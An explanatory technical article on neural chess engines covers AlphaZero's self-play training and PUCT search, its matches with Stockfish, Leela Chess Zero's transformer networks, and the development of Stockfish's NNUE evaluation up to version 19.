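For at least four decades the strongest chess programs had used alpha-beta search, and in 2017 the best of them still used hand-written evaluation functions. In December of that year DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, presented an engine that used neither. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes how AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and a neural network with random weights, played 44 million games against itself, and then beat Stockfish 8 in a 100-game match without losing a game. Stockfish searched 70 million positions per second and AlphaZero only 80,000.

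### Policy and value

AlphaZero's network takes a position and produces two outputs, a policy and a value. The policy gives each legal move a probability, which estimates how much the search should explore that move. The value estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The policy replaces an alpha-beta engine's move-ordering rules, and the value replaces its evaluation function.

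The input consists of 119 grids of 8 × 8 numbers. They show where each kind of piece stands now and where it stood in the previous seven positions, along with facts the rules require, such as castling rights and repetitions. The input does not indicate that a queen is worth more than a pawn. Unlike an evaluation function that adds up separate terms, a network can learn that two features matter only together.

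Chess programs had used neural networks before AlphaZero. Matthew Lai, who later joined the AlphaZero team, had trained an engine called Giraffe by self-play to about the level of an international master, and DeepChess had learned from human games to play like a strong grandmaster. Both used alpha-beta search, and according to Silver and colleagues, such programs could not compete with engines that used faster, hand-written evaluation functions. Other programmers had tried Monte Carlo tree search, the method AlphaZero uses, but their engines were much weaker than those with alpha-beta.

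### How the search chooses moves

Monte Carlo tree search builds its tree one position at a time. Each simulation starts at the root and follows moves until it reaches a position the network has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates this position, and the engine uses the value to update the average for every move on the path. It changes the value's sign at each ply because a good result for one side is bad for the other. When time runs out, the engine plays the move it has visited most often.

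On the way down, the engine always follows the move with the highest PUCT score (predictive upper confidence bounds applied to trees). Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer*, written by the team behind an engine that copies AlphaZero's method, gives the formula as

PUCT = Q + c × P × √N_total / (1 + N)

Q is the average value found so far after the move, P is the policy's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has visited it, and N_total is the number of visits to the position before it. The constant c sets the balance between exploring other moves and concentrating on the best ones so far. The second term is large for moves with a high P and few visits, and it shrinks each time the engine visits the move.

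Suppose the search has visited a position 100 times, with the visits divided among three moves. The values in the table run from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, as in AlphaZero's published pseudocode, and c is 1.25.

| Move | P | N | Q | Exploration term | PUCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 60 | 0.55 | 1.25 × 0.50 × 10 / 61 = 0.102 | 0.652 |
| B | 0.30 | 30 | 0.58 | 1.25 × 0.30 × 10 / 31 = 0.121 | 0.701 |
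| C | 0.20 | 10 | 0.48 | 1.25 × 0.20 × 10 / 11 = 0.227 | 0.707 |

The engine follows C, even though C has the lowest average, because ten visits provide little evidence. If the new position gets a value of 0.40, C's average falls to 0.473 and its PUCT score to 0.682, so the next simulation follows B. If the value is 0.90, C's score rises to 0.728 and the engine follows it again.

In fact c grows slowly as the search proceeds. In the forum thread *Alphazero news* (2018), Lai posted the settings from the pseudocode, which make c equal to

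1.25 + ln((N_total + 19,653) / 19,652)

The value of c is still about 1.25 after 100 visits but reaches 5.2 after a million. This growth keeps a long search from concentrating on one move too early. Leela had used a fixed c, and Leela Chess Zero's *AlphaZero paper, and Lc0 v0.19.1* (2018) reports that the engine tended to stick to one move in long searches and never switch.

The search can still miss a strong move if the policy gives it a very low probability. With the settings above, a move with a probability of 0.1 per cent gets its first visit after about 13,000 simulations if it needs an exploration term of 0.2 to catch up. AlphaZero ran that many simulations at the root in a fraction of a second, but most positions several plies deeper never receive that many visits.

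AlphaZero also averages the scores of the positions it searches, whereas alpha-beta passes the single best score at each node back towards the root. Suppose 30 positions are all level and the network's errors on them are random, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average of the 30 values will typically be wrong by about 0.02, but the highest will be about 0.2 too high, and alpha-beta would choose it. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging therefore suits a neural network, whose errors can be large and unpredictable. However, in an average, 29 harmless replies could hide one that wins a queen. PUCT reduces this danger by sending more and more visits to the winning reply, until it dominates the average. Stockfish has since combined alpha-beta with a neural network very successfully, so the argument against alpha-beta was weaker than it looked in 2017.

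### Learning from self-play

AlphaZero's training games used the same search, with 800 simulations per move. The program added random noise to the policy at the root, so that the search would sometimes try moves the network had rejected, and chose moves in proportion to their visits, so that the games would differ. Each position then supplied two lessons: the share of visits that each move had received, π, and the final result of the game, z. Training adjusted the network's weights θ to reduce

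loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + k‖θ‖²

where v is the value and p the policy. The sum runs over all moves, and the last term, with its small constant k, discourages large weights. If the network gave a position a value of 0.2 and the side to move went on to win, the first term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. If the policy gave three moves probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent and the visits were split 20, 70 and 10, the second term is 1.14. It would fall to its minimum of 0.80 if the policy matched the visits.

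Training works because a search usually finds better moves than the policy does alone. The policy learns to predict the search's choices, so the next search starts from a better policy and finds even better moves, and the cycle repeats. Game results, which the rules of chess determine, keep the network from learning only from its own judgments.

Training for chess took about nine hours and 700,000 steps, each using 4,096 positions. DeepMind generated the games on 5,000 first-generation tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google designed for neural networks. It used another 64 second-generation TPUs to adjust the weights according to the preprint, or 16 according to Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, in test games at one second per move.

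The four hours seem less remarkable given the amount of hardware used. Generating the games took 45,000 TPU-hours, equivalent to running a single chip for more than five years. According to the preprint, 800 simulations took 40 milliseconds, so the 5,000 chips could together evaluate 100 million positions per second, or more than 3 trillion in nine hours. AlphaZero's thinking time during a match does not include any of this computation.

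### The matches against Stockfish

DeepMind's first match drew immediate complaints. The chess site chess24 later listed the main ones, which were that Stockfish had too little memory for its hash table, ran on an unusual number of cores and had to spend exactly one minute on every move. *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*, posted to a Lichess forum by Pineta, reproduces a statement in which Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, explained the last objection. He said Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into making it recognise critical positions and spend extra time on them, which a fixed minute per move made useless. Others called AlphaZero's TPUs a supercomputer.

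DeepMind ran a much larger match for the 2018 paper. The table gives the conditions of both. The Elo figures follow from the scores.

| | 2017 preprint | 2018 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| AlphaZero's wins, losses, draws | 28, 0, 72 | 155, 6, 839 |
| AlphaZero's lead in Elo | 100 | 52 |
| Time for each side | 1 minute per move | 3 hours plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's hardware | 64 threads | 44 cores |
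| Stockfish's hash table | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| AlphaZero's hardware | 4 TPUs | 4 first-generation TPUs and 44 cores |
| Positions per second, AlphaZero | 80,000 | 60,000 |
| Positions per second, Stockfish | 70 million | 60 million |

*Inside the (deep) mind of AlphaZero* (Albert Silver, 2018), an article for the chess news site ChessBase, is the source for the size of the hash table in 2018 and adds that Stockfish also had endgame tablebases this time. The article puts AlphaZero's lead at 104 Elo, but 574.5 points from 1,000 games correspond to only half that. Lai believed that the preprint's speeds came from the starting position and that the later, lower ones were averages over all moves, so the drop doesn't mean that either engine had become slower.

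The smaller lead in 2018 suggests that the critics were partly right. Chance is unlikely to explain the change, since the 95 per cent margins of error are about 33 Elo for the first match and 8 for the second. Part of it is probably due to better conditions for Stockfish, and part to longer games, which usually produce more draws. But AlphaZero still won clearly, even though DeepMind had addressed the objections about thinking time, memory and cores. It took the time control and the number of cores from the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a series of online tournaments.

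Further matches addressed other doubts. AlphaZero beat a version of Stockfish with a strong opening book, won from common human openings and from the openings of the 2016 TCEC championship, and beat a development version of Stockfish from January 2018. According to the Chess.com article *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (2018), the result against this newer version was virtually identical to the main match. The newer version included more than a year of improvements, made mainly by playing Stockfish against itself, but apparently few of them helped against AlphaZero.

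The hardware objection can't be answered perfectly, because Stockfish can't use TPUs and AlphaZero's network runs poorly on ordinary processors. The best evidence comes from matches in which AlphaZero had less time than Stockfish. It still won with a tenth of the time, searching about one position for every 10,000 that Stockfish searched. Silver and colleagues estimate that a first-generation TPU evaluates positions about as fast as a Titan V, a graphics card of the time. Four TPUs running for a tenth of the time therefore did less than half the work that one Titan V could do in the full time, so AlphaZero did not need a supercomputer to win.

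But nobody outside DeepMind could repeat the tests. Asked why the company didn't release the program, Lai said that it depended heavily on Google's own systems and that releasing it would take a lot of work for little scientific value. He argued that the published pseudocode was enough for others to reproduce the method.

Players were at least as interested in AlphaZero's style as in its results. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) quotes the grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who was struck by how its pieces swarmed around the opponent's king. The engine often gave up material early for an advantage that appeared only much later. Engines with hand-written evaluation functions had been less likely to do this, because those functions start from the values of the pieces.

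### Leela Chess Zero

Volunteers had already begun to reproduce AlphaZero. Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who had written a similar engine for Go, and Gary Linscott, who built Fishtest, developed Leela Chess Zero (Leela or Lc0). *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes it as an open-source engine that a distributed network of contributors trains continuously. Volunteers' computers play the training games, as DeepMind's 5,000 TPUs did for AlphaZero.

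The AlphaZero preprint left out details, so Leela, the first reproduction, differed from the original. When the full paper appeared, Leela's developers found eight differences and released a test version with the new settings within days. Leela had played random moves, including some blunders, throughout each training game, whereas AlphaZero's pseudocode limited them to the first 15 moves. The developers thought this explained why Leela rated drawn endings too highly, since the opponent in its training games might still blunder. Another difference was that Leela had trained on the latest 500,000 games rather than the latest million.

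Leela's developers have since changed its value output to give separate probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, so Leela can distinguish a dead draw from a wild position in which either side may win. They also added an output that estimates how many moves remain. To estimate the value of an unvisited move, Leela now starts from the average value of the current position and subtracts an amount that grows as the search covers more of the moves the policy favours.

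They also had to adapt the search to graphics cards, which are efficient only when they evaluate many positions at once. PUCT chooses one position at a time and needs its value to choose the next. To fill a batch, AlphaZero temporarily counted each unfinished simulation as a loss, which steered the next simulation towards a different move. Leela increases only the visit count and leaves the average value unchanged. This leads to more sensible choices, but two simulations more often reach the same position and waste a place in the batch.

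Each of Leela's evaluations is slow but informative. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) matched Stockfish against Leela in sets of at least 1,000 games, limiting the number of positions each could search. Stockfish, which uses a small neural network, needed about 81,000 positions per move to play as well as Leela did with 400, a ratio of about 200 to 1. The ratio may differ in longer searches. Leela's evaluations are good enough that Stockfish's developers have trained their own network on them.

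### From convolutional networks to transformers

AlphaZero used a convolutional network, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring squares. Silver and colleagues acknowledged that this suited Go better than chess, where a queen can cross the board in one move. If each layer reaches one square further, information about a bishop on a1 needs seven layers to reach h8. Leela's developers first added squeeze-and-excitation layers, according to *Chess AI* (2021). These summarise the whole board and use the summary to adjust the network's local calculations.

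Leela's developers later replaced the convolutional design with a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. A transformer divides its input into tokens and uses a mechanism called attention to let each token use information from any other within a single layer. In Leela, each of the 64 squares is a token. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) examines a version with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters, which are the adjustable numbers in a network.

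A plain transformer has to learn from scratch which squares are connected. Chessformer, which Monroe and colleagues developed with Leela's team, adds what they call geometric attention bias. For each position, the network computes extra weights for all 64 × 64 pairs of squares, which can, for example, strengthen the connection between squares a rook's move apart. One part of the network emphasised many kinds of piece movement early in the game and king moves late in it. In tests with small networks of about 4 million parameters, those with this addition scored 83 Elo higher than those using the simplest way of telling a transformer which square is which.

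To measure the gain in a full engine, the researchers matched a version of Leela using a Chessformer with 191 million parameters against one using a convolutional network with 195 million. They ran 2,000 games at each of three time controls. The base times in the table are approximate because the researchers adjusted them to the speed of each graphics card.

| Base time per side | Chessformer's wins, losses, draws | Gain in Elo |
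|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 846, 223, 931 | 112 |
| 16 seconds | 806, 186, 1,008 | 111 |
| 32 seconds | 779, 190, 1,031 | 105 |

Each gain has a margin of error of 7 Elo, so quadrupling the time made little difference. The games were still very fast. Like Stockfish's own test matches, they were between versions of one engine and started from unbalanced openings, so the gain against other opponents would probably be smaller. The two networks also came from different training runs, so the new architecture may not account for all of the gain. The Chessformer learned from games that an earlier transformer version of Leela played in 2024, and became stronger than the network that produced them.

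Versions of Leela with slightly weaker Chessformer networks have won three TCEC events ahead of Stockfish. Leela beat Stockfish in the final of TCEC Cup 11, a knockout tournament with 32 engines, and also won the Swiss 6 and Swiss 7 tournaments, each with about 40 engines. Opponents play few games against each other in these formats, and Monroe and colleagues still describe Stockfish as generally the strongest engine, with Leela often a close second.

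### Playing without search

If a network learns to predict the result of a search, it may be able to play well without searching. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind tested this in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) by training transformers on positions that Stockfish had analysed. Their networks estimate the value of every legal move and play the one with the highest estimate. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level.

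The same network was rated only 2299 in a tournament against other programs, so its Lichess rating is a poor guide to its strength relative to engines. Playing blitz may also have inflated that rating, because people blunder when short of time and the network needs no time to calculate. Its knowledge still came from search, since Stockfish had searched every position used in training.

Monroe and colleagues later tested their Chessformer against this network, using a rating scale that keeps the older network at 2299. Playing by policy takes one evaluation per turn, while playing by value takes one for each legal move.

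| Network and method | Elo | Chess puzzles solved | Arithmetic operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's transformer, value | 2299 | 94.2% | 427 billion |
| Leela's convolutional network, policy | 2096 | 82.1% | 12.5 billion |
| Leela's convolutional network, value | 2168 | 92.5% | 249 billion |
| Chessformer, policy | 2374 | 93.5% | 7.6 billion |
| Chessformer, value | 2466 | 97.2% | 152 billion |

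With a single evaluation, the Chessformer beat DeepMind's network by 75 ± 37 Elo while using less than a fiftieth of the computation.

Search still adds a great deal of playing strength. Ruoss and colleagues rated one Leela network at 2292 Elo when it played by policy, 2418 by value and 2858 with 400 simulations per move, a gain of 440 over the better searchless method. They called this network convolutional, but *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) identifies it as a 15-layer transformer, which would explain why it did much better than the convolutional network in the table.

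### New algorithms and new processors

Most of AlphaZero's parts already existed. Programmers had tried neural evaluation and Monte Carlo tree search in chess, and DeepMind had combined policy, value and self-play in AlphaGo Zero, its Go engine. AlphaZero showed that this combination, given no chess knowledge beyond the rules, could beat the best alpha-beta engine. It dropped some features of AlphaGo Zero that worked only for Go, such as rotating and reflecting the board to get eight training positions from one.

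On ordinary processors, though, the method would have been far too slow for a match. One evaluation by the 191-million-parameter Chessformer takes 7.6 billion operations, so a modern processor core that performs 100 billion operations per second could do about 13 evaluations a second. In the 2018 match, Stockfish searched about 1.4 million positions per second on each of its cores, or roughly 100,000 times as many. Even if each of Leela's evaluations is worth 200 of Stockfish's positions, Leela would still be far behind. Graphics cards and TPUs, which perform huge numbers of multiplications at once, closed most of that gap.

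Training depended on the new chips even more than playing did. AlphaZero could have played its matches more slowly on a single TPU, but generating the training games in a reasonable time took thousands of chips or, in Leela's case, many volunteers' machines.

Later progress came partly from software alone. In the Chessformer match, both versions of Leela had the same graphics cards and the same time, and the stronger network needed about 40 per cent fewer operations per evaluation than the convolutional one. The researchers also trained the new network on games that Leela had already played, which avoided the most computationally intensive part of AlphaZero's method. Training therefore took much less computing power, but only because volunteers had already supplied the computing power for those games.

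## NNUE: a neural evaluation fast enough for alpha-beta search

Leela's networks need a graphics card and would be far too slow for alpha-beta search on an ordinary processor. An efficiently updatable neural network (NNUE, its initials reversed) is small enough to run on one. After each move, the engine adjusts the output of the network's large first layer instead of recalculating it. Stockfish adopted NNUE in August 2020 and immediately gained about 90 Elo.

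### From shogi to Stockfish

Yu Nasu designed NNUE for shogi, a Japanese game related to chess. Most of the top shogi programs at the time had a weight for each arrangement of a king and two other pieces, and they scored a position by adding up the weights of all the arrangements on the board. After a move, they only had to subtract the weights that no longer applied and add the new ones. Nasu (2018) pointed out in *EUNN* that such a sum can't express that an arrangement is useful in one situation and useless in another.

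A neural network can express this, but the large convolutional networks that other shogi programmers had been trying needed a graphics card and large batches of positions. Alpha-beta search has trouble supplying such batches because the score of one position often decides which position it visits next. According to Nasu, no shogi program with a large convolutional network had matched the best programs by March 2018, except AlphaZero on its special chips.

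Nasu's network evaluates one position at a time on an ordinary processor. He chose its size so that his program would search as many positions per second as it did with the older kind of evaluation function. His paper contains no test results, but other programmers soon adopted the design. The wiki article *Stockfish NNUE* names two programs that used it successfully, YaneuraOu and Kristallweizen, which finished first and second in the 2019 world computer shogi championship.

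Both programs already used a search based on Stockfish's. Motohiro Isozaki, YaneuraOu's author, wrote in *Stockfish NNUE* (2020), a guide for chess players, that shogi programmers had borrowed ideas from Stockfish for about five years and given almost nothing back. Hisayori Noda, known as Nodchip, added NNUE to Stockfish 10 in 2019, partly to return the favour. The same year, Isozaki predicted that the network would make Stockfish about 100 Elo stronger. Few people took notice until the summer of 2020, when volunteers trained better networks and the new version began to beat the original.

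### The first Stockfish network

Each input to the network is a yes-or-no fact about where a king and one other piece stand, such as "my king is on g1 and my knight is on f3". With 64 squares for the king, 64 for the other piece and ten kinds of piece (five for each side), there are 40,960 combinations. The first Stockfish network had 41,024 inputs, including 64 unused ones left over from shogi, in which players can put captured pieces back on the board.

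The engine keeps two sets of these inputs, one for each king. In the set for Black's king, a white knight counts as "their knight" and the board is rotated, so both sets can share the same weights. At the start of a game there are 30 pieces besides the kings, so exactly 30 inputs in each set are on.

Rotating the board suits shogi, whose starting position looks the same from both sides. In chess the kings start opposite each other, so rotation put a black king on e8 in the same place as a white king on d1, and the network had to learn the two sides' usual positions separately. Later versions flip the board from top to bottom instead.

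Every input has 256 weights. For each king, the engine starts with 256 constants and adds the weights of the inputs that are on, which gives a list of 256 numbers. The two lists form the accumulator. The list for the side to move comes first, so that the score can depend on whose turn it is. The engine then passes all 512 numbers through three small layers.

| Layer | Numbers in | Numbers out | Weights | Bits per weight |
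|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs to accumulator, for each king | 41,024 | 256 | 10,502,144 | 16 |
| First small layer | 512 | 32 | 16,384 | 8 |
| Second small layer | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 8 |
| Output | 32 | 1 | 32 | 8 |

Before each of the three small layers, the engine replaces negative numbers with 0 and numbers above 127 with 127. This clipping lets the network do more than add up weights. Suppose one of the 256 sums starts at −60, and an enemy queen and an enemy knight each add 60 to it when they are near the king. After clipping, the result is 0 with neither piece or only one of them near the king, and 60 with both, which the later layers can use as a danger signal. Without clipping, each piece would always count for the same amount.

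All the numbers are integers. In the small layers, the integer 64 represents a weight of 1, so a weight of 0.30 is stored as 19, which represents 19/64, or about 0.297. This loses some precision, but vector instructions process small integers very quickly. Integer additions are also exact, so the accumulator doesn't drift from its correct value after thousands of updates, as it could with rounded decimals.

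The inputs leave out some facts about the position, including castling rights and whether a pawn can be captured en passant, according to cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine*. These omissions matter little because the search applies the full rules of chess and uses the network only to score the positions where it stops.

### Updating the accumulator

The first layer has more than 99.8 per cent of the weights, but most moves change very few of its inputs. If White opens with the knight from g1 to f3, "my king is on e1 and my knight is on g1" turns off, and the same statement with f3 turns on. The engine subtracts the 256 weights of the first input and adds those of the second:

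new sums = old sums − weights(knight on g1) + weights(knight on f3)

With made-up numbers for three of the 256 sums, the update looks like this:

| | Sum 1 | Sum 2 | Sum 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 40 | −15 | 90 |
| Subtract weights for g1 | 5 | 2 | −10 |
| Add weights for f3 | 12 | −6 | 8 |
| After the move | 47 | −23 | 108 |
| After clipping | 47 | 0 | 108 |

The engine keeps the unclipped sums because it needs them for the next update. It then does the same for Black's king. When the search takes the move back, the engine can reverse the update or restore a saved copy. These updates suit alpha-beta search, which usually goes between positions that differ by a single move.

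The next table compares the work for one king's half of the accumulator, when 30 pieces besides the kings are on the board.

| Method | Inputs processed | Additions and subtractions |
|---|---|---|
| Process every input, on or off | 41,024 | 10,502,144 |
| Add up only the inputs that are on | 30 | 7,680 |
| Update after a capture | 3 | 768 |
| Update after a quiet move | 2 | 512 |

A capture changes three inputs because it also removes the captured piece. Updating the sum after a quiet move takes one-fifteenth as much work as adding up all the active inputs again.

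King moves take more computation because every input in a king's half includes that king's square. When White's king goes from g1 to h1, all the active inputs in its half turn off and a different set turns on. The engine has to add up the whole half again, which takes up to 7,680 additions, or 7.5 times the 1,024 operations that a quiet move by another piece needs for both halves. Black's half doesn't change, since the first network didn't count kings among the other pieces. Kings move often in endgames, but there are fewer pieces to add up. With six pieces left besides the kings, the same king move takes only 1,536 additions.

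Because the update takes so little computation, the small layers account for most of the computation in each evaluation. They need 17,440 multiplications every time, because a change in one part of the accumulator affects all 32 numbers in the next layer. With 256-bit vector instructions, that takes about 545 multiplication instructions, compared with 64 instructions to update both halves of the accumulator after a quiet move. Nasu kept these layers small for this reason.

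### Fewer positions, better judgement

In shogi, Nasu had aimed for no loss of speed. Stockfish did slow down, because its hand-written evaluation was faster than the network, and perhaps also faster than the function Nasu had replaced. Copeland reported in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that the new version could search more than 50 million positions per second, half as many as before but 500 times as many as Leela. In the TalkChess thread *this will be the merge of a lifetime* (2020), one programmer found it remarkable that a network with 20 megabytes of weights only halved the speed.

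In tests, the finished Stockfish 12 lost less speed. Klein's *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reports about 4.6 million positions per second on a cheap desktop processor, 61 per cent of Stockfish 11's 7.5 million. In Kaufman's match between the two versions, the figure was about 76 per cent. The slowdown depends on the processor's vector instructions, and Stockfish 12 also used the network in fewer positions than the version Copeland described.

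Klein writes that the search depth almost halved, but seems to have confused depth with speed. At an effective branching factor of 1.8, visiting half as many nodes reduces the search depth by little more than one ply. Stockfish 12 even searched about a quarter of a ply deeper than Stockfish 11 in Kaufman's match, probably because the developers had also improved the search.

Klein also compared the engines' evaluations of positions from a game that Stockfish 8 had lost to AlphaZero. In an endgame where Stockfish, playing Black, was a pawn ahead, Stockfish 8 evaluated the position as level and Stockfish 11 put White ahead by a quarter of a pawn. Stockfish 12 put White, the eventual winner, ahead by a full pawn. In an earlier position, however, Stockfish 12 still chose the rook move that Stockfish 14 rated as a blunder, and its evaluation showed White's advantage only a move later. Klein used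 positions that Stockfish 8 was known to have misjudged, so they illustrate the improvement but give little indication of its size.

Matches measure the combined effect of both changes. Kaufman found that Stockfish 12 was 116 Elo stronger than Stockfish 11, and guessed that Stockfish 11 would need three to four times the speed to play as well. This agrees with the older measurement that each doubling of time added about 73 Elo, since at that rate 116 Elo corresponds to about three times the speed. Stockfish lost between a quarter and a half of its speed to the new evaluation, but the evaluation and other improvements together added far more Elo than the slowdown took away.

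### Why the published gains differ

The gains reported for NNUE in 2020 range from 80 to 130 Elo. The lower figures come from comparing the same version of Stockfish with and without the network, and the higher ones from comparing Stockfish 12 with Stockfish 11.

| Versions compared | Conditions | Gain in Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Network on and off, 6 August 2020 | 60,000 games, 10 seconds plus 0.1 per move, one thread | 93 |
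| Network on and off, 6 August 2020 | 40,000 games, 20 seconds plus 0.2 per move, eight threads | 89 |
| Stockfish 12 and 11, Kaufman | 500 games, 2 minutes plus 1 second per move, one thread | 116 |
| Stockfish 12 and 11, Kaufman | 426 games, the same times, four threads | 112 |
| Stockfish 12 and 11, the team's progression tests | probably 40,000 games | about 130 |

The first two results, each with a margin of error of about 2 Elo, come from Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation*, which cautiously summarised them as a gain of more than 80 Elo. The gain hardly changed with eight times as many threads and twice the time, so the network's advantage was not limited to very fast games on one core.

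The 130 points reported by Doggers came from the team's progression tests. According to the Chessprogramming Wiki, each side in that August's tests had 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move on one core, or half that time on eight cores. Kaufman's two results are lower, but each has a margin of error of about 18 Elo, so they don't contradict the team's estimate.

The last comparison includes two gains that the first does not. Within hours of adding the network, Stockfish's developers accepted a patch from the contributor MJZ1977 that used the network only when material was fairly balanced (MJZ1977, 2020, *Dev Builds » 20200806-1946*). If one side is a rook ahead, a rough evaluation is usually good enough, and the hand-written one was faster. *Stockfish NNUE* credits this hybrid with up to 10 per cent more speed and 20 Elo. The comparison with Stockfish 11 also includes several months of other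 work, which Kaufman's estimates imply was worth at least 16 Elo. Adding 93, 20 and 16 gives 129, very close to the reported 130, but the match is partly luck because the three figures come from different test conditions.

The best estimate for the network alone in August 2020 is therefore about 90 Elo, or 110 with the hybrid. Switching the network off in a later version would have overstated the gain, because the developers went on to tune the search for the network, and some of their changes made Stockfish weaker with the hand-written evaluation. For this reason, in early 2021 Lichess went back from Stockfish 12 to an earlier version for some browsers that still needed the old evaluation.

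Stockfish 12 was free, so human players could benefit from it too. In *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026) call it the largest improvement from one Stockfish version to the next between 2015 and 2023. In 3.9 million slow games between humans, they found that the share of draws rose from about 24 to 28 per cent after 2020, even between the same pairs of players, as would happen if everyone had become stronger. Better preparation with engines is a plausible cause, but the pandemic interrupted play at the same time, and the data do not record who used an engine.

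### How a small network learns from a slower teacher

The network starts with no chess knowledge, so it needs training positions that already have good scores. Stockfish's first networks learned from millions of positions that the engine itself had scored with a moderately deep search. Training gradually adjusts the weights to bring the network's score, which it computes without searching, closer to the score from the search.

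Suppose the hand-written evaluation function scores a position as level, but a search finds that Black will win a trapped knight eight plies later. The search's score, about three pawns in Black's favour, becomes the network's training target. After many such examples, the network gives a low score to a trapped knight without searching, even in positions not in its training data. As in AlphaZero's training, searches with the improved network then provide better targets for the next one. According to cp4space, producing these targets takes far more computation than training the network, since each target requires thousands of evaluations.

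The choice of training positions also matters. Like Shannon's formula, a small network can't judge a position in the middle of an exchange. In *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset*, Tan and Watkinson Medina (2024) built an engine for Chinese chess and trained its network only on quiet positions. They discarded any position with a check. They also discarded any position whose immediate score differed by more than 0.6 pawns from the score after following captures, or by more than 0.7 from the score after a normal search. They warn that an engine trained only on level positions may give away two rooks and still score the position as equal.

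Their network won 65 per cent of its games against the evaluation function it replaced, a lead of about 100 Elo, though the paper doesn't give the number of games. The old function was only a table of values for each piece on each square. It also produced the network's training scores, so anything more the network learned presumably came from search.

From Stockfish 14 on, the developers also used a stronger teacher, Leela. Leela's team gave them billions of positions it had evaluated, and they combined these with billions evaluated by Stockfish. By version 18, the data from Leela covered more than 100 billion positions. For version 19, Stockfish's developers used hundreds of billions of positions and had a strong Leela network score all of them again, so that every training target came from the same source. Different sources can give different scores to similar positions, and a network trained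 on both learns scores somewhere in between.

Leela's network is slow, but it evaluates each training position only once, before anyone plays a game. Stockfish's small network learns from these evaluations, and Stockfish can then use it in every search. The Chessformer described in the previous section uses 7.6 billion arithmetic operations per evaluation. The first Stockfish network used roughly 36,000 after a quiet move, about 200,000 times fewer.

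The small network can still hold a lot of knowledge because it uses different weights for different positions. At most 30 inputs are on for each king, so an evaluation uses at most 15,360 of the 10.5 million weights in the first layer. The weights for a king on g1 can encode what matters after castling, and the weights for a king on d5 can encode what matters in an endgame, without slowing either evaluation.

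Some of the teacher's knowledge is still lost. In the 2023 matches described earlier, Stockfish needed to search about 200 positions for every one that Leela searched to play equally well. But Stockfish can search far more than 200 times as many positions as Leela, so it can be the stronger engine even though its network learned from Leela's.

These networks are also quick to train. The PyTorch trainer that Gary Linscott and Tomasz Sobczyk started for Stockfish 14 produces a good network on a graphics card in a couple of hours, so developers can try many designs and use Fishtest to choose among them, as they do with search patches. Since version 18 they have used written training recipes, which let anyone repeat a long series of training stages with one detail changed.

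### The end of the hand-written evaluation

The 2020 hybrid still needed the hand-written evaluation for lopsided positions. The network in Stockfish 14 handled large differences in material better and could specialise in different phases of the game. According to the Chessprogramming Wiki, it had 45,056 inputs and 520 outputs for each king. It had more inputs than the 2020 network mainly because it counted the kings as pieces, so a move by one king also changed the inputs for the other.

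The first layer grew much more in later versions. Stockfish's source file *nnue architecture* gives it 3,072 outputs for each king, so a quiet move takes 6,144 additions and subtractions in each half, 12 times as many as in 2020. The engine saves some time in the next layer by skipping values that clipping has set to zero.

Stockfish 16.1, released in 2024, completely removed the hand-written evaluation, which programmers had refined for years using grandmasters' concepts and, later, Fishtest. The developers kept the hybrid design but used a second, smaller network for positions that one side was clearly winning. The smaller network evaluated these positions better than the hand-written code had.

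The developers removed the second network in Stockfish 19 because it had evaluated some positions poorly, and the engine now evaluates every position with the main network. A shortcut like this helps only if the time it saves outweighs the mistakes it introduces, and that balance changes whenever the main network becomes faster or more accurate.

### Threats and pawn pairs

The king-relative inputs show where the pieces stand but not which pieces attack each other. A rook on a1 attacks a rook on a8 only if the squares between them are empty. To detect this attack, the network has to combine the inputs for both rooks with those for every piece that could stand between them, and its later layers are too small to do this for every rank, file and diagonal.

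Stockfish 18 therefore added threat inputs, in a network design called SFNNv10. Each threat input is on when one piece attacks the square on which another stands (sscg13, 2025, *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949*). For example, "White bishop on g5 attacks black knight on f6" is now a single input. The engine can compute attacks exactly with a few bitboard operations, so it makes sense to supply them as inputs rather than have the network infer them.

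Threat inputs make each update require more computation. When a knight moves, its own attacks change, and the attacks of any bishop, rook or queen whose line it blocked or now blocks may change too. The next design, SFNNv11, reduced this work by removing threats against kings. In *Dev Builds » 20260204-1726*, sscg13 (2026) estimates that the change saved 0.8 threat updates per accumulator update and 13 megabytes of weights. The engine lost no measurable strength, which is unsurprising because the search handles a check by examining the replies, so the network has little use for an input that indicates one.

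By Stockfish 19, the design had reached SFNNv16, which removed more redundant threat inputs and added pawn-pair inputs. These presumably describe two pawns on particular squares, such as white pawns on c3 and c4. Shannon's 1950 formula subtracted half a point for a doubled pawn. A network with pawn-pair inputs can instead learn a separate value for each pair of doubled pawns, and that value can depend on the rest of the position.

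Stockfish 19 also introduced quantization-aware training. Developers normally train a network with decimal weights and round them to integers at the end, which can make it play slightly worse. The new method accounts for the rounding during training, so that other weights can adjust to it. The resulting network is just as fast.

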